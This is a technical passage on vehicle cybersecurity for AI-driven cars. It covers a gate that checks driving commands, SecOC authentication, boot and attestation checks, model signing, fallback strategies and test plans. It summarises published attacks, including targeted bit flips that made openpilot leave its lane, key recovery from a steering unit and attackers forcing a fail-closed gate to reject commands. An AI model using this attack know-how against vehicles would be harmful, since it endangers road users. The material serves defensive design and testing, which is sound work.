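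| Its keys | Someone else produces valid tags | Protected key storage | Misuse by software that may use the key |
| The model's weights | The model steers off the road | A signed model file, and further checks while driving | Whether the original model was any good |
| The software that runs the model | The same weights produce different commands | Measured boot and attestation | Anything that happened since the last measurement |

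Limits and calibration are hard to sign because they legitimately differ between cars. The signature should cover the vehicle's identity, or someone could install a genuine file from a different vehicle. It should also cover a version number that can only rise, so that an old file with a known mistake no longer passes. Some values, such as the exact angle of a camera, change after a repair, so nobody can sign them in advance. The gate can only check that these values lie within a range the maker has signed.

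### Checks at start-up

In secure boot, each piece of software checks the next one before running it. The first piece is stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. Each piece calculates a hash of the next, a short value that changes if any bit of that software changes, and uses the maker's public key to confirm that the maker signed that hash. If a check fails, the computer stops or loads a backup copy.

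A gate that has started this way has loaded code the maker signed, but that code may still contain flaws, as Tesla's update software did.

Dafoe, Chen and Chen (2026), in *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs*, put the usual start-up limit for small vehicle computers at 50 to 100 ms, which is generally too short to check a signature over all the software. They describe two published workarounds. One lets the controller start work while a security processor checks the software in the background, beginning with the most important blocks. The other checks the software at shutdown, ready for the next start. The first leaves the controller running for a while on software that has not been fully checked, and the second may miss a change made while the car is parked.

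The DACER design checks random samples of a controller's firmware while the car is running. Suppose an intruder has altered 4 of the firmware's 400 blocks, and each check reads 100 blocks. One check misses all four about 31% of the time, and three independent checks all miss them about 3% of the time. On a test bench of Raspberry Pi computers, producing the proof for a 200 KiB sample took about 40 ms and verifying it took about 32 ms. The controllers also challenge one another, so a hijacked controller can't hide a failed check by staying silent.

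When a check fails, the storage hardware restores the last good firmware, which took 1.3 s in a bench test. But the malicious copy keeps running in working memory until the controller restarts, and a brake controller should not restart while the car is moving. DACER therefore reports the failure to the vehicle's main computer, which decides when to restart the controller. Dafoe and colleagues do not specify how it should decide. They also consider only intruders who write to permanent storage, so their design does not cover malicious software that exists only in working memory.

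### Attestation and the age of its evidence

Measured boot records which software runs but doesn't block any of it. Each stage hashes the next stage, stores the hash in protected hardware, and then runs that stage whatever the hash is. In a process called attestation, the computer can later send these hashes, signed with a key held in its protected hardware, to another device, which compares them with the expected values. Measured boot suits the AI computer because a computer that fails this check can still start up and download a repair while the gate refuses its commands.

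Attestation describes a computer's software at the time the evidence was produced, and the software may have changed since. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, studied an emergency vehicle requesting priority at a traffic light. They simulated the vehicle but used real security hardware for the roadside computer that decides whether to grant the request. That computer renewed the evidence about its own software every 2 s, and its settings allowed gaps of up to 10 s. A vehicle at 110 km/h travels 61 m in 2 s.

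The researchers set three separate conditions: the evidence must be valid, it must be recent enough, and the decision must arrive in time to act on it. They required the evidence to be no older than the time the vehicle had left when it made the request. Of 60 combinations of distance, speed and evidence age, 46 met the conditions reliably with a 2 s interval and only 24 with a 10 s interval. Shortening the interval only requires changing a setting, so it is the first thing to try.

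A decision took 0.42 s on average in that test, or 42 command intervals in the example car. A gate with similar hardware therefore could not require new evidence for every command, but it could require evidence before the driving function switches on and periodically afterwards. An intruder who gets in just after one measurement has until the next one to act, so the gate shouldn't loosen its limits for an AI computer that has just passed the check.

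The device that evaluates the evidence has to be separate from the device being checked. Nikou and colleagues ran both functions on the same machine and concede that a hijacked machine could suppress the result of its own check. In a car, the gate can check the AI computer, and a different controller should check the gate.

### Where the keys are kept

A hardware security module, or HSM, is a separate protected processor that stores keys and does the cryptography. Software on the main processor sends it a message and gets back a tag, but never handles the key. A trusted execution environment does a similar job inside the main processor. The hardware divides the processor into a normal world, which runs the operating system, and a secure world, whose memory the operating system can't read. This needs no extra processor, but the secure world shares a chip with the software it guards against.

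Some designs avoid storing the root key. Suriyanarayanan and Iacob (2026), in *Securing the AI-Driven Vehicle*, propose deriving keys from small manufacturing differences between memory cells, so that each chip can recreate its own key at start-up.

*My car, My keys* (Melching and Hogan, 2024) reports that researchers recovered authentication keys from a production steering unit. The unit's ordinary firmware handled the keys, although a hardware security module (HSM) should do this. The carmaker had given each vehicle its own key, so a key from one car doesn't work on another. If all cars of that model had shared a key, an attacker could have dismantled one steering unit and forged commands for all of them. Keys should therefore differ between vehicles, but this limits the damage only if each key is hard to recover.

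Separate keys make repairs harder, because a replacement steering unit arrives without the car's key. Under a Toyota service bulletin (2020), technicians use the company's diagnostic tool to write security keys after such a replacement. Anyone who can run a tool like that may be able to make the car trust a new device, so the tool belongs in the inventory of paths to the actuators.

### Who holds the signing key

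An HSM stops an intruder from copying a key but not from using it. If the AI computer signs its own commands, an intruder who controls its software can pass any command to the HSM and get back a valid tag.

Alternatively, the gate can hold the key that the actuator controllers accept and sign only commands that have passed every check. The AI computer still needs a key, but that key works only on the link to the gate.

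| Who signs for the actuators | What an intruder on the AI computer can get signed | What a valid tag shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software on the AI computer | Anything, and the intruder can take the key away | The sender has the key |
| An HSM attached to the AI computer | Anything, while the intrusion lasts | The command came through that computer's HSM |
| The AI computer's secure world, after identifying the program | Whatever the hijacked program has permission to send | Which program sent the command |
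| The gate, after checking the command | Only commands inside the safe envelope, the set of states and commands the gate accepts | The command passed the gate's checks |

The gate's tag proves that much only if several things are true of the implementation:

- The gate's HSM releases the key only after secure boot has verified the gate's code. Otherwise an altered gate could still sign.
- No diagnostic or test mode reaches the signing function without going through the checks.
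- The gate signs the same bytes it checked. It should copy each command into its own memory first, so that nobody can change the command between the check and the signature.
- No device other than the gate and the controller that receives the command holds the key.

A more cautious design could require two tags on each steering command, one from the AI computer and one from the gate, so that a hijacked gate could not create commands by itself. The second tag would take more space in each message. More seriously, the gate could no longer trim a command that slightly exceeds a limit, because the AI computer's tag would not match the new value, and it could not order braking after the AI computer had failed. The controllers would need an exception for such commands, which a hijacked gate could exploit.

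### How SECV identifies the sender

SECV, the design that Kayondo and colleagues built for the link between a car's connected computer and its gateway, signs messages in the secure world after identifying the program that sent them. It works as follows:

1. At start-up, the connected computer measures its software and sends the results to the gateway. The gateway's HSM compares them with stored values. If they match, the two sides set up a fresh key that lasts until the next start.
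2. When an application starts, a protected part of the operating system checks the carmaker's signature on the program and on the list of messages it may send. A program that fails this check doesn't run.
3. The secure world gives each application its own message buffer. The application can write to it, but the network software and the drivers can only read it.
4. Only the secure world can operate the CAN hardware. When a driver asks it to send a message, the secure world works out from the buffer's address which application wrote the message, then looks for the message's identifier on that application's list.
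5. If the identifier is on the list, the secure world signs the message and sends it. The gateway's HSM verifies the tag before the gateway applies its ordinary filtering rules.

An intruder in the network software or a device driver can therefore no longer get the gateway to accept a forged or altered message, but can still block messages.

In tests on an automotive chip, SECV added 6.5% to transmission overhead on average (a geometric mean) and lost 1.5% more messages in extreme bursts, when messages follow one another without a gap. The effect in these bursts was greatest for 8-byte messages, as on classic CAN, where throughput fell by 11.1%. With at least 1 ms between messages, the effect was negligible, and recorded traffic from real cars contained no shorter gaps. A 10 ms gap between driving commands is well above this 1 ms level.

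Those burst measurements do not include the cryptography. Adding a MAC lengthened the round trip by 0.18 ms, less than 2% of the interval between commands, and raised the gateway's processor load by 8.6%. Setting up trust at start-up took about 6 ms.

SECV assumes that the secure world and the protected part of the operating system are sound. It excludes physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing, and it treats the computers behind the gateway as harmless. The assumption about the secure world matters most, and the researchers cite flaws in OP-TEE, the secure-world operating system they used. They count about 5,900 lines of trusted code, which seems to exclude OP-TEE and the existing Linux code inside the protected part. They also reason through each type of attack instead of testing it on the prototype.

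SECV has a more basic limit on an AI computer, because the driving program's list of permitted messages has to include steering and braking. If an intruder takes over that program while it runs, or the model makes a mistake, the bad commands still come from the right program and carry permitted identifiers. Limiting how often an application may send, as Kayondo and colleagues suggest, wouldn't stop bad commands sent at the normal rate. SECV can give a gate good evidence that a command came from the driving program and not, say, the music player, but the gate still has to check the command's values.

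### From a signed file to a running model

The OpenSSF Model Signing specification is a standard way to sign a model. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes the signature as covering a hash of each file in the model's folder. NVIDIA signs the models in its online catalogue this way, but data-centre operators who download them must set up signature checks themselves. A signature gives no protection unless something checks it, so a car's software should refuse to load a model without a valid signature.

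Signing only a model's weights leaves its settings open to undetected tampering. Publishers often leave the templates and settings around a signed model unsigned, and *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examined an attack that works through them. Signing the whole bundle, and checking it when the model runs, prevents the attack. A driving model also comes with settings, such as a file that defines what each output number means. If someone reverses the sign of the curvature in that file, the car will steer left on right-hand bends even though the model's weights are unchanged.

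Another gap appears when engineers convert a trained model to less precise numbers, as they often do to make it run faster on a small chip. The converted file has a different hash, so the original signature no longer covers it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is about this gap in language models, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every transformation requires a new measurement and a new signature. A carmaker should therefore convert the model, test the converted version, and then sign the exact file the car will load.

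### Flipped bits in memory

After the signature check, the weights stay in working memory while the car is driving. Radiation or low voltage can flip a bit there, and some flips matter far more than others. Recent versions of openpilot store weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers. In that format, flipping one particular bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, searched openpilot's model for the most harmful pairs of bits, then flipped each pair at a dangerous moment in a driving simulator. The car left its lane in 76% of the 400 runs and collided in 85.5%. Flipping random pairs caused no collisions. Accidental flips are therefore unlikely to hit a dangerous pair, but someone with a copy of the weights can search for one. Flips chosen to steer the car right caused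 a hazard in 1.3 s on average. The method also worked on openpilot 0.10.3, which has a redesigned model, although the car left its lane in only half of those runs.

The researchers made these changes in software and did not show that anyone could cause the two flips in a real car's memory. They chose pairs because standard error-correcting memory can repair only one wrong bit per block. However, it normally detects two wrong bits in the same block, and it can repair both if they are in different blocks. The result therefore applies most directly to a computer that has no error correction or ignores its memory's error warnings.

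Other work has deliberately caused bit flips in real graphics processors, which run many AI models. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that a single flip could cut the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56 to 80%. Error correction was off in that experiment, and switching it on stopped the attack. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) later got past error correction by producing errors that it could not repair, including some that it did not detect. When the hardware did detect an error it could not repair, the processor stopped all its programs and needed a reset, which would also stop a driving model running on it.

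NVIDIA has since updated its guidance. According to an advisory from OSG (2026), a research-computing organisation, error correction is not a complete defence, and operators should combine it with memory isolation and monitoring of error counts. All the affected cards were workstation models, and the attacker had to be able to run programs on them, so the findings don't show that the chips in cars are vulnerable. But a carmaker can't rule out deliberate bit flips by citing error correction alone, especially if downloaded apps share a graphics processor with the driving model.

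The simplest defence is to recalculate the hash of the weights while the car is driving. If a full pass takes 1 s and gives its result only at the end, a bit that flips just after it has been read can go unnoticed for almost 2 s, until the next pass finishes. By then the car could have left its lane. Checking a separate hash for each block of weights roughly halves the delay.

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the model's behaviour instead. Counters in the AI chip record statistics for each layer of the network, such as the share of outputs that are zero, and a small detector compares them with normal patterns. The detector was up to 98% accurate on vision models and added about 10% to the model's running time. False alarms matter as much as missed attacks here. If a model produces 20 outputs a second and the detector wrongly flags one in 1,000, the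 driver gets a false alarm every 50 seconds on average.

After detecting damage to the model, the car also has to repair or replace it. *SANAI* (2026) stores error-correcting information inside the weights, so the computer can repair some damage without extra memory. BARE-AI moves suspicious weights back towards their usual range. This restored most of the accuracy of vision models, but it leaves the car with a model nobody has tested. Reloading the signed copy takes longer but restores the model the maker tested.

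### Devices the owner chooses

A controller that rejects forged commands also rejects commands from equipment the owner has bought, such as the devices that run openpilot. Hackaday's *Extracting SecOC Keys from a 2021 Toyota RAV4 Prime* (2024) explains that the authentication tags shut out both car thieves and third-party devices. *Toyota's Sword in Rock situation*, a community page, notes that neither comma.ai nor the owner can control the newer Toyotas that use these tags without each vehicle's key.

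Melching and Hogan object that owners can't install devices the manufacturer hasn't approved, and they published their work so that owners could run openpilot. A petition, *Urge Toyota to Support OpenPilot Integration*, asks Toyota to give each buyer a unique key for a comma.ai device.

The dispute is part of a larger one over the right to repair. In a letter to Ford, the Office of Senator Warren (2024) accuses carmakers of hypocrisy for citing data-sharing concerns against independent repair shops while profiting from sharing drivers' data with insurers. That is a fair challenge to the industry's motives, but it doesn't settle whether handing out a steering key is safe.

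The case for keeping the key secret is strongest for steering and brakes. A thief or a careless device maker could obtain any key that an owner can pass on, and a previous owner might keep a copy after selling the car. The steering controller also can't tell a well-tested device from a badly made one, and the carmaker may be blamed after a crash.

Much of this objection concerns handing over the gate's own key, which isn't necessary. The gate could store a separate key for the owner's device, accept a new one only while the car is parked, delete it when the car is sold, and put the device's commands through the same checks as the carmaker's. A bad device could then do no more than a hijacked AI computer. Toyota's diagnostic tool already writes keys into replacement parts, so adding a key after the car has left the factory is technically possible. Another reason to offer this is that a complete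 lockout gives skilled owners a motive to break the protection, and thieves can use what they publish. But changing how keys are arranged doesn't settle who is responsible if a command that passed the gate causes a crash.

### An unaltered model can still drive badly

The driving model that mistook a white lorry for bright sky would pass every check in this section, because nobody had tampered with it. In the simulations by Zhao and colleagues, the older openpilot model left its lane in 1% of runs even though its weights were intact. If someone slipped misleading examples into the training data, the carmaker would sign the resulting model like any other, and its signature would be valid.

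Evidence that a model drives well has to come from testing its driving. Tamper detection shows that a particular car loaded the same model and settings that the testers used, which makes their evidence relevant to that car.

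## What the vehicle does when a command is rejected

Blocking a steering command can put the car in danger even when the rejection is correct, because the car still needs steering from another source. If the gate in the example car blocks a command on a straight road at low speed, a moment without steering does no harm, but on a motorway bend the car starts to leave its lane at once.

### Fail-closed, fail-safe and fail-operational

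Three terms describe how a design behaves when something goes wrong:

- A fail-closed component blocks a command whenever its checks fail or it cannot complete them.
- A fail-safe vehicle reaches a safe state after a failure, such as standing on the hard shoulder.
- A fail-operational vehicle keeps driving after a failure, perhaps more slowly or with fewer functions.

"Fail-closed" describes the gate, while "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" describe the whole vehicle. A fail-closed gate makes a car fail-safe only if the fallback can bring the car to safety from wherever it is when the gate blocks a command. A lift can clamp its brakes and stay where it is, but a car at 30 m/s needs at least 5 s and 75 m to stop, and something has to steer it until then. Without an attentive driver, the car therefore has to stay fail-operational until it is safe.

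The fallback also depends on which component rejects the command. If the gate rejects a command from the AI computer, the gate can still send a command of its own. If the steering controller rejects the gate's commands, perhaps because of a lost counter or a damaged key, it will also reject any fallback command the gate sends over the same link. The fallback then has to start in the steering controller or reach it by another route.

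### Whether doing nothing is safe

comma.ai's rule for level 2 systems, that "doing nothing is always a safe option", comes with a warning in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*: "You must never rely on your car to take or maintain an action". For people who modify openpilot, this is a sensible rule. Dropping a command can't make the motor jerk the wheel, and the rule discourages designs that are safe only if the car acts.

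The comparison with an ordinary car is weak because the driver of an ordinary car is already steering through a bend. With openpilot, the motor steers, so when its torque disappears the driver has to notice, grip the wheel and turn it. comma.ai accepts modified versions of openpilot with either camera monitoring or a hands-on-wheel detector, so a driver monitored by camera can meet the attention requirement with both hands off the wheel.

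Suppose the example car is travelling at 30 m/s around a bend with a radius of 450 m, which requires 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration. If the steering returns to straight ahead, the car will be ½ × 2 × t² metres off its path after t seconds. If it started mid-lane, with 0.85 m to spare on each side, it will cross the line after 0.92 s. A driver with both hands on the wheel may well correct the steering in time. A driver who takes the 2.5 s that Zhou and colleagues assumed will be more than 6 m off the path, or nearly two lanes.

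The same problem arises when the gate blocks a braking command. If the car is 100 m from a stationary queue when the gate wrongly rejects a request to brake at 6 m/s², a driver who reacts after 2.5 s has 25 m left to brake and hits the queue at about 88 km/h. If the gate had accepted the request, the car would have stopped 25 m before the queue.

Doing nothing is safe in a supervised car only if the driver can take over in time. The rule that doing nothing is safe doesn't apply to driverless cars, because nobody is there to take over, and comma.ai never claimed that it did.

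### How many rejected commands a bend allows

The fault-tolerant time is the longest a fault can last before it can cause a hazard. If the hazard is crossing the lane line, the fault-tolerant time is shorter than the 0.92 s from the example, because by then the car is moving sideways at 1.8 m/s and nothing can stop that motion instantly.

Let a be the sideways acceleration the bend needs and L the most the gate permits. During a fault of length t, the car drifts ½at² and reaches a sideways speed of at. The fallback needs a just to follow the bend, so only L − a is left to correct the drift. Adding the distance the car drifts while the fallback corrects it gives

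total drift = ½at² × L/(L − a)

With a = 2 m/s² and L = 3 m/s², the total is 3t². The car has 0.85 m to spare, so the fault can last 0.53 s. If the fallback needs 0.2 s to take over and turn the wheels, 0.33 s remains. At one command every 10 ms, the gate can reject 33 commands in a row before the fallback must start taking over.

| Situation | Longest fault | Left after 0.2 s to take over | Rejections in a row |
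|---|---|---|---|
| Bend needing 2 m/s², car in mid-lane | 0.53 s | 0.33 s | 33 |
| The same, but the car is already 0.3 m towards the outside | 0.43 s | 0.23 s | 22 |
| Bend needing 2.5 m/s², car in mid-lane | 0.34 s | 0.14 s | 13 |
| The first bend, with a fallback that may use 5 m/s² | 0.71 s | 0.51 s | 51 |
| The first bend, taken at 20 m/s | 1.16 s | 0.96 s | 96 |

These figures assume that the steering straightens instantly and that the correction starts at full strength. Real steering takes time to straighten and to build up to full correction, so a maker would have to measure both delays.

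On a bend that needs the full 3 m/s², the formula gives a tolerance of zero, because the fallback has no steering capacity left for corrections. The fallback should therefore have a higher steering limit than the driving model, or the model should slow the vehicle before bends that come close to the limit.

For the worst row in the table, a gate could start the fallback after ten rejections in a row, or 100 ms. It should also count rejections over a longer window, because a gate that accepts only every tenth command never reaches ten rejections in a row, even though the car is getting few new steering commands.

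Ten rejections are far fewer than some freshness failures cause. These are the recovery times of the designs described earlier, with the drift on the 2 m/s² bend if the car goes straight meanwhile:

| How the receiver recovers | Time | Genuine commands rejected | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| It asks the sender to resynchronise | 25 ms on average | 2 or 3 | Under 1 mm |
| It restarts from a bound saved every 16 frames | Up to 0.24 s | Up to 24 | 6 cm |
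| It waits for a synchronisation message | Up to 2.6 s | Up to 255 | 6.5 m |
| It restarts from a bound saved every 1,024 frames | Up to 15 s | Up to 1,536 | Off the road |

Only the first is fast enough for the ten-command limit. The gap that broke the synchronisation also counts towards that limit, so if the steering controller has already missed 120 ms of commands, the limit has passed before recovery begins. The fallback therefore can't wait for resynchronisation and needs a way to steer that doesn't depend on the lost counter.

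### How an attacker can use rejection

In a fail-closed design, anyone who can make the checks fail can block commands to the car without having a cryptographic key or forging anything. Each thing the gate requires before approving a command gives an attacker another way to do this. If the gate requires a synchronised clock, a recent camera image and fresh attestation, an attacker can stop the automation by disrupting any one of them.

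Blocking is still the better choice for steering. On the 2 m/s² bend, a forged command that steers the wrong way at 3 m/s² takes the car 2.5 m off its path in one second. If the controller blocks the command and the steering straightens, the car moves only 1 m off its path in that time. If the fallback works, the attacker can cause only an unwanted stop.

The gate's response should depend on why a check failed. AUTOSAR distinguishes a wrong tag from a check that the receiver could not finish, for example because the cryptographic service was busy. Each has its own retry limit. A busy service may recover within a few milliseconds, but repeated wrong tags may mean someone is sending forged messages.

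Lost messages can also look like an attack. AUTOSAR's *Requirements on Secure Onboard Communication* (2024) describes how this can happen when a command and its tag travel in separate frames. If one frame goes missing, the receiver may pair the command with the wrong tag. The check then fails, and the application may treat the failure as an attack. AUTOSAR wants software to report message loss as loss. If the gate only retries after a loss but shuts down the channel after a suspected attack, mistaking one for the other lets a loose connector cause a shutdown.

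When a message arrives while the receiver is still checking an earlier one of the same kind, AUTOSAR lets the maker choose whether to replace the earlier message, reject the new one or queue it. Testers should confirm that invalid frames can't block genuine steering commands under the chosen setting.

#### Attacks that authentication does not stop

Baek, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *The Vehicle May Be Sick*, tested eight attacks on the diagnostic communication of a 2021 Hyundai Elantra. Diagnostic data often needs more than one CAN frame, so a transport protocol splits it into numbered pieces for the receiver to reassemble. In three attacks, unexpected pieces disrupted reassembly. A professional diagnostic tool then showed zero fault codes, with no error message. In another test, the tool reported a fuel-vapour leak, although it normally found none in that car. Some identification checks took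 up to six times as long as usual.

Baek and colleagues argue that the three attacks would also work in a car with SecOC, because SecOC authenticates the message, while the attacks interfere with the control information that the receiver uses to assemble it. The argument is sound, but they did not test a protected car, and they left effects on vehicle control to future work. A steering command that fits in one frame never goes through this protocol, so the results don't show that anyone can block steering this way. The more immediate concern is that the attacks could keep a security fix from reaching the gate, since the researchers expect them to disrupt firmware transfers.

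The diagnostic tool in the study apparently fell back on a default value when it had no data. If a gate did that with the distance to the car ahead, it could treat a missing measurement as a clear road, so missing data needs its own value that every check treats as a failure. Baek and colleagues also recommend discarding an out-of-sequence piece immediately instead of letting it end the transfer. Similarly, a gate should drop a bad command without closing the channel that carried it.

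#### What link encryption adds

Protection can also block traffic when nobody is attacking. *Safe and Secure MACsec Implementation in the Context of ISO26262* (Lorenz, 2023) lists the failure modes that come with MACsec, a method of protecting Ethernet links. The slides are from NXP, which makes networking chips for cars.

MACsec blocks nearly all traffic until the two ends have set up a secure session. If a link between the AI computer and the gate restarts while the car is on a bend, either the new session has to be ready within the fault-tolerant time or the fallback must already be steering. The slides don't include a set-up time, so a carmaker has to measure it on its own hardware.

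The method also changes each frame, so the chip must calculate a new checksum. If a fault corrupts the data inside the chip before then, the new checksum will match the corrupted data. Lorenz's remedy is to protect the data during processing and deliberately spoil the checksum of a damaged frame so that the next receiver discards it. A configuration error can also send frames to the wrong secure channel.

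The safety analysis therefore has to include the security hardware, and someone has to check how the car behaves when that hardware fails. This is not an argument against encryption. Lorenz adds that fail-operational systems need more than end-to-end checks. A checksum or counter can reveal that a steering command is missing, but it cannot supply the missing command.

### Overriding a failed check

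SecOC lets other software in the receiving computer override a check's result. The requirements document requires only forced rejection, so that a receiver can refuse all messages during a suspected attack or loss of synchronisation. The software specification adds forced acceptance, which is available only if the maker enables it.

| Override | What the receiver does | When it is defensible for driving commands |
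|---|---|---|
| Drop, for a set number of messages | Rejects them without checking | While the receiver resynchronises, if the fallback is already steering |
| Drop, until further notice | Rejects all of them without checking | After a confirmed intrusion, once another channel controls the car or it has parked |
| Pass, for a set number or until further notice | Checks each message, records failures and accepts it anyway | On a closed test track, to count false rejections before switching enforcement on |
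| Skip, for a set number or until further notice | Accepts messages without checking | In the factory or workshop before the computers have keys, with the car unable to move |
| Cancel | Returns to normal checking | At every start, and before the driving function switches on |

A limited override lasts for a set number of commands, stored as an 8-bit value, so the maximum is 255. At 100 commands a second, that is 2.55 s, which is short for a workshop procedure but very long when the vehicle is on a bend.

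Production steering controllers should have forced acceptance disabled, so that they never act on commands that fail authentication. A controller can't distinguish a failure in its key storage from an attack. If it starts accepting everything after a run of failed checks, an attacker can provoke the failures and then send forged commands. Forced acceptance would help if key storage failed on the 2 m/s² bend, because genuine commands would still be arriving and using them would keep the car in its lane. However, a second channel with its own key handles the same emergency without this weakness.

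Gentle braking is the most plausible exception. If the car in the earlier braking example slows at only 2 m/s², the van 30 m behind it gets less than 4 m closer. A brake controller could accept an unauthenticated request of that strength if the authenticated channel had failed. Someone could misuse this exception to stop the car, but anyone who can cause commands to be rejected may already be able to do that. The controller itself would have to enforce the 2 m/s² limit.

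AUTOSAR warns that overrides can also produce incorrect freshness values if the software that manages those values relies on the verification results. The controller might then reject genuine commands after someone cancels the override. Depending on the configuration, an override can apply to every message type that uses the same freshness value, so one meant for a parking function could affect other messages too. A separate setting restricts the override to one message type.

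### Comparing the fallbacks

**Holding the last command** works well for a few tenths of a second. Suppose a bend tightens so that the sideways acceleration needed to follow it rises by 1 m/s² every second. If the gate keeps sending the last accepted steering value, the vehicle will be t³/6 metres off its intended path after t seconds.

| Time without new steering | Steering returns to straight ahead | Last steering value held |
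|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 9 cm | 0.5 cm |
| 1 s | 1 m or more | 17 cm |
| 2 s | 4 m or more | 1.3 m |

To hold the last accepted value, the gate has to send it as a new command with a new tag, or the steering controller's 50 ms timeout will expire. The gate should hold steering, and braking if it is moderate, but if the last accepted command was to speed up, it should cut the motor torque to zero.

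**Reducing authority** means leaving the driving model in control but tightening the limits on what it can command. This suits an intermittent fault. Slowing from 30 to 20 m/s on the first bend nearly triples the number of rejections the car can tolerate, from 33 to 96. The car must slow down before the gate tightens the steering limit. If the gate cuts that limit to 1 m/s² while the bend still needs 2 m/s², the limit itself will put the car 0.5 m off its path within a second.

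**Switching to an independent channel** is the only one of these remedies that still works if the gate or its link to the steering fails completely. The second channel needs its own computer, power supply and wiring. It can be much simpler than the driving model, like the safe controller in a Simplex design, but it also needs its own limits and key. Without them, commands could reach the steering through it unchecked.

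The backup also needs regular testing. Lorenz describes the latent fault, in which a safety mechanism breaks and nobody notices until a second fault makes it necessary. If a backup fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and is never tested, there is about a 5% chance that it has failed after 5,000 hours of driving. Testing it at every start means a fault can go unnoticed for at most one trip.

**A planned stop** is usually how the other remedies end if no driver takes over. Braking gently at 2 m/s² from 30 m/s gives the traffic behind more warning than an emergency stop, but it takes 15 s and 225 m, and reaching the hard shoulder may take longer. The backup has to steer throughout.

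The AI computer can send a complete stopping path along with its normal commands. The gate checks each path and stores the latest one it approves, so the vehicle has a path to follow if the AI computer fails a moment later. The stored path goes out of date as traffic moves, so the backup also needs a sensor that can detect an obstacle on it.

### The robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan

A stop can itself create a hazard, as it did in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. From 20:57, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on major roads across the city. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes some standing in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. Gioino (2026) reports in Fortune that over a hundred cars froze and that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. GDN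 Online reports that the doors did open but that some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic.

Police reported no injuries, but other drivers ran into some of the stopped cars. *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (ChinaEVHome, 2026) gives the account of a driver who couldn't avoid hitting one on an elevated road. The collision badly damaged the front of the driver's car, and the authorities ruled that both sides shared liability. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) also mentions videos of rear-ended cars. At 80 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 83 m to stop, which may be further than the driver can see around a bend or past a lorry.

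It is not certain that the cars were carrying out a fallback as designed. Police called the stoppage a system failure. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum risk" strategy of stopping where they were. But FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that the company had still not published the cause when the service partly restarted in August.

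If the cars did stop because they lost their cloud link, two design choices made the stop dangerous. The cars stopped in their lanes, although losing a remote link doesn't by itself disable a car's sensors or steering. They also all depended on the same link, so they stopped at once and overwhelmed the staff who could have helped a single stranded car. FintecDaily quotes a passenger whose screen promised staff within about five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. Anyone able to cut such a link deliberately could stop a whole fleet.

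China's draft mandatory safety standard for automated driving, completed in June 2026, addresses the first choice. According to 凤凰网科技, the car's own system must respond reasonably when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and may not leave the problem to remote staff.

Remote staff can also get more requests than they can handle promptly, even when the cars have no faults. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day. The cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but occasionally request a confirmation check. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Waymo said that a spike in these requests delayed responses and added to the congestion. For illustration, if 20 people each take 30 s to answer a request and 100 cars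 send one at once, the last car waits two and a half minutes for its answer. A car that stays stopped until it gets an answer should therefore select a place to wait before it sends the request.

### Choosing a fallback

The right response depends on which command the gate or controller rejected and on who can take over:

| Rejected command | Driver supervising | No driver |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Cut the motor torque and tell the driver | Cut the motor torque and keep steering; plan a stop if rejections continue |
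| Steering at road speed | Hold for up to 100 ms, sound an alert, then let a simple backup keep the lane until the driver takes over | Hold for up to 100 ms, switch to the independent channel, slow down and stop off the road |
| Steering while parking | Brake to a standstill | Brake to a standstill |
| Braking harder than other evidence supports | Reduce it to the permitted limit and alert the driver | Reduce it to the limit; the backup brakes harder if its own sensors show an obstacle |
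| Braking with a failed tag | Reject it and alert the driver; separate emergency braking stays active | Reject it; the independent channel controls the brakes |
| Diagnostic request or update | Reject it and change nothing else | Reject it and change nothing else |

A level 2 system without backup steering can only partly follow the second row. Its maker then has to either show that drivers take over in time on the sharpest bend where the system operates, or restrict it to gentler bends and lower speeds.

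The design also needs a rule for returning control to the driving model. After a single missed deadline, a second or two of acceptable commands may be enough to return it. After repeated failed tags, the fallback should finish the stop, and the driving function should stay off until someone has examined the car. Otherwise an attacker could make the car switch back and forth between the model and the fallback, and each switch on a bend would let the car drift for another 0.2 s.

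## Testing the boundary against faults and attacks

The example car's fallback should begin to take over after ten rejected steering commands in a row and be steering 0.2 s later. Those figures are calculated, so the maker still has to show that the real gate achieves them. It makes sense to start testing with single rules, where mistakes are easy to find, and finish with the complete car in traffic.

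Testers need to record how many unsafe commands the gate let through, how many safe commands it blocked, how long the fallback took to take over steering, and where the car ended up. The first count means little without the second, because a gate that blocks every command lets no unsafe ones through.

| Stage | What the testers do | What they measure | Pass criterion for the example car |
|---|---|---|---|
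| Unit tests | Give each rule values just inside and just outside its limit | Unsafe values passed, good values blocked | None of either |
| Fault injection | Delay, freeze, drop or corrupt each input to the gate | Unsafe commands passed; time to fallback | No unsafe command reaches an actuator; the fallback steers within 0.3 s |
| Replay and forgery | Resend old commands and send commands with wrong tags, on a bench | Commands that move the actuator; good commands lost meanwhile | No false command accepted; never ten good commands lost in a row |
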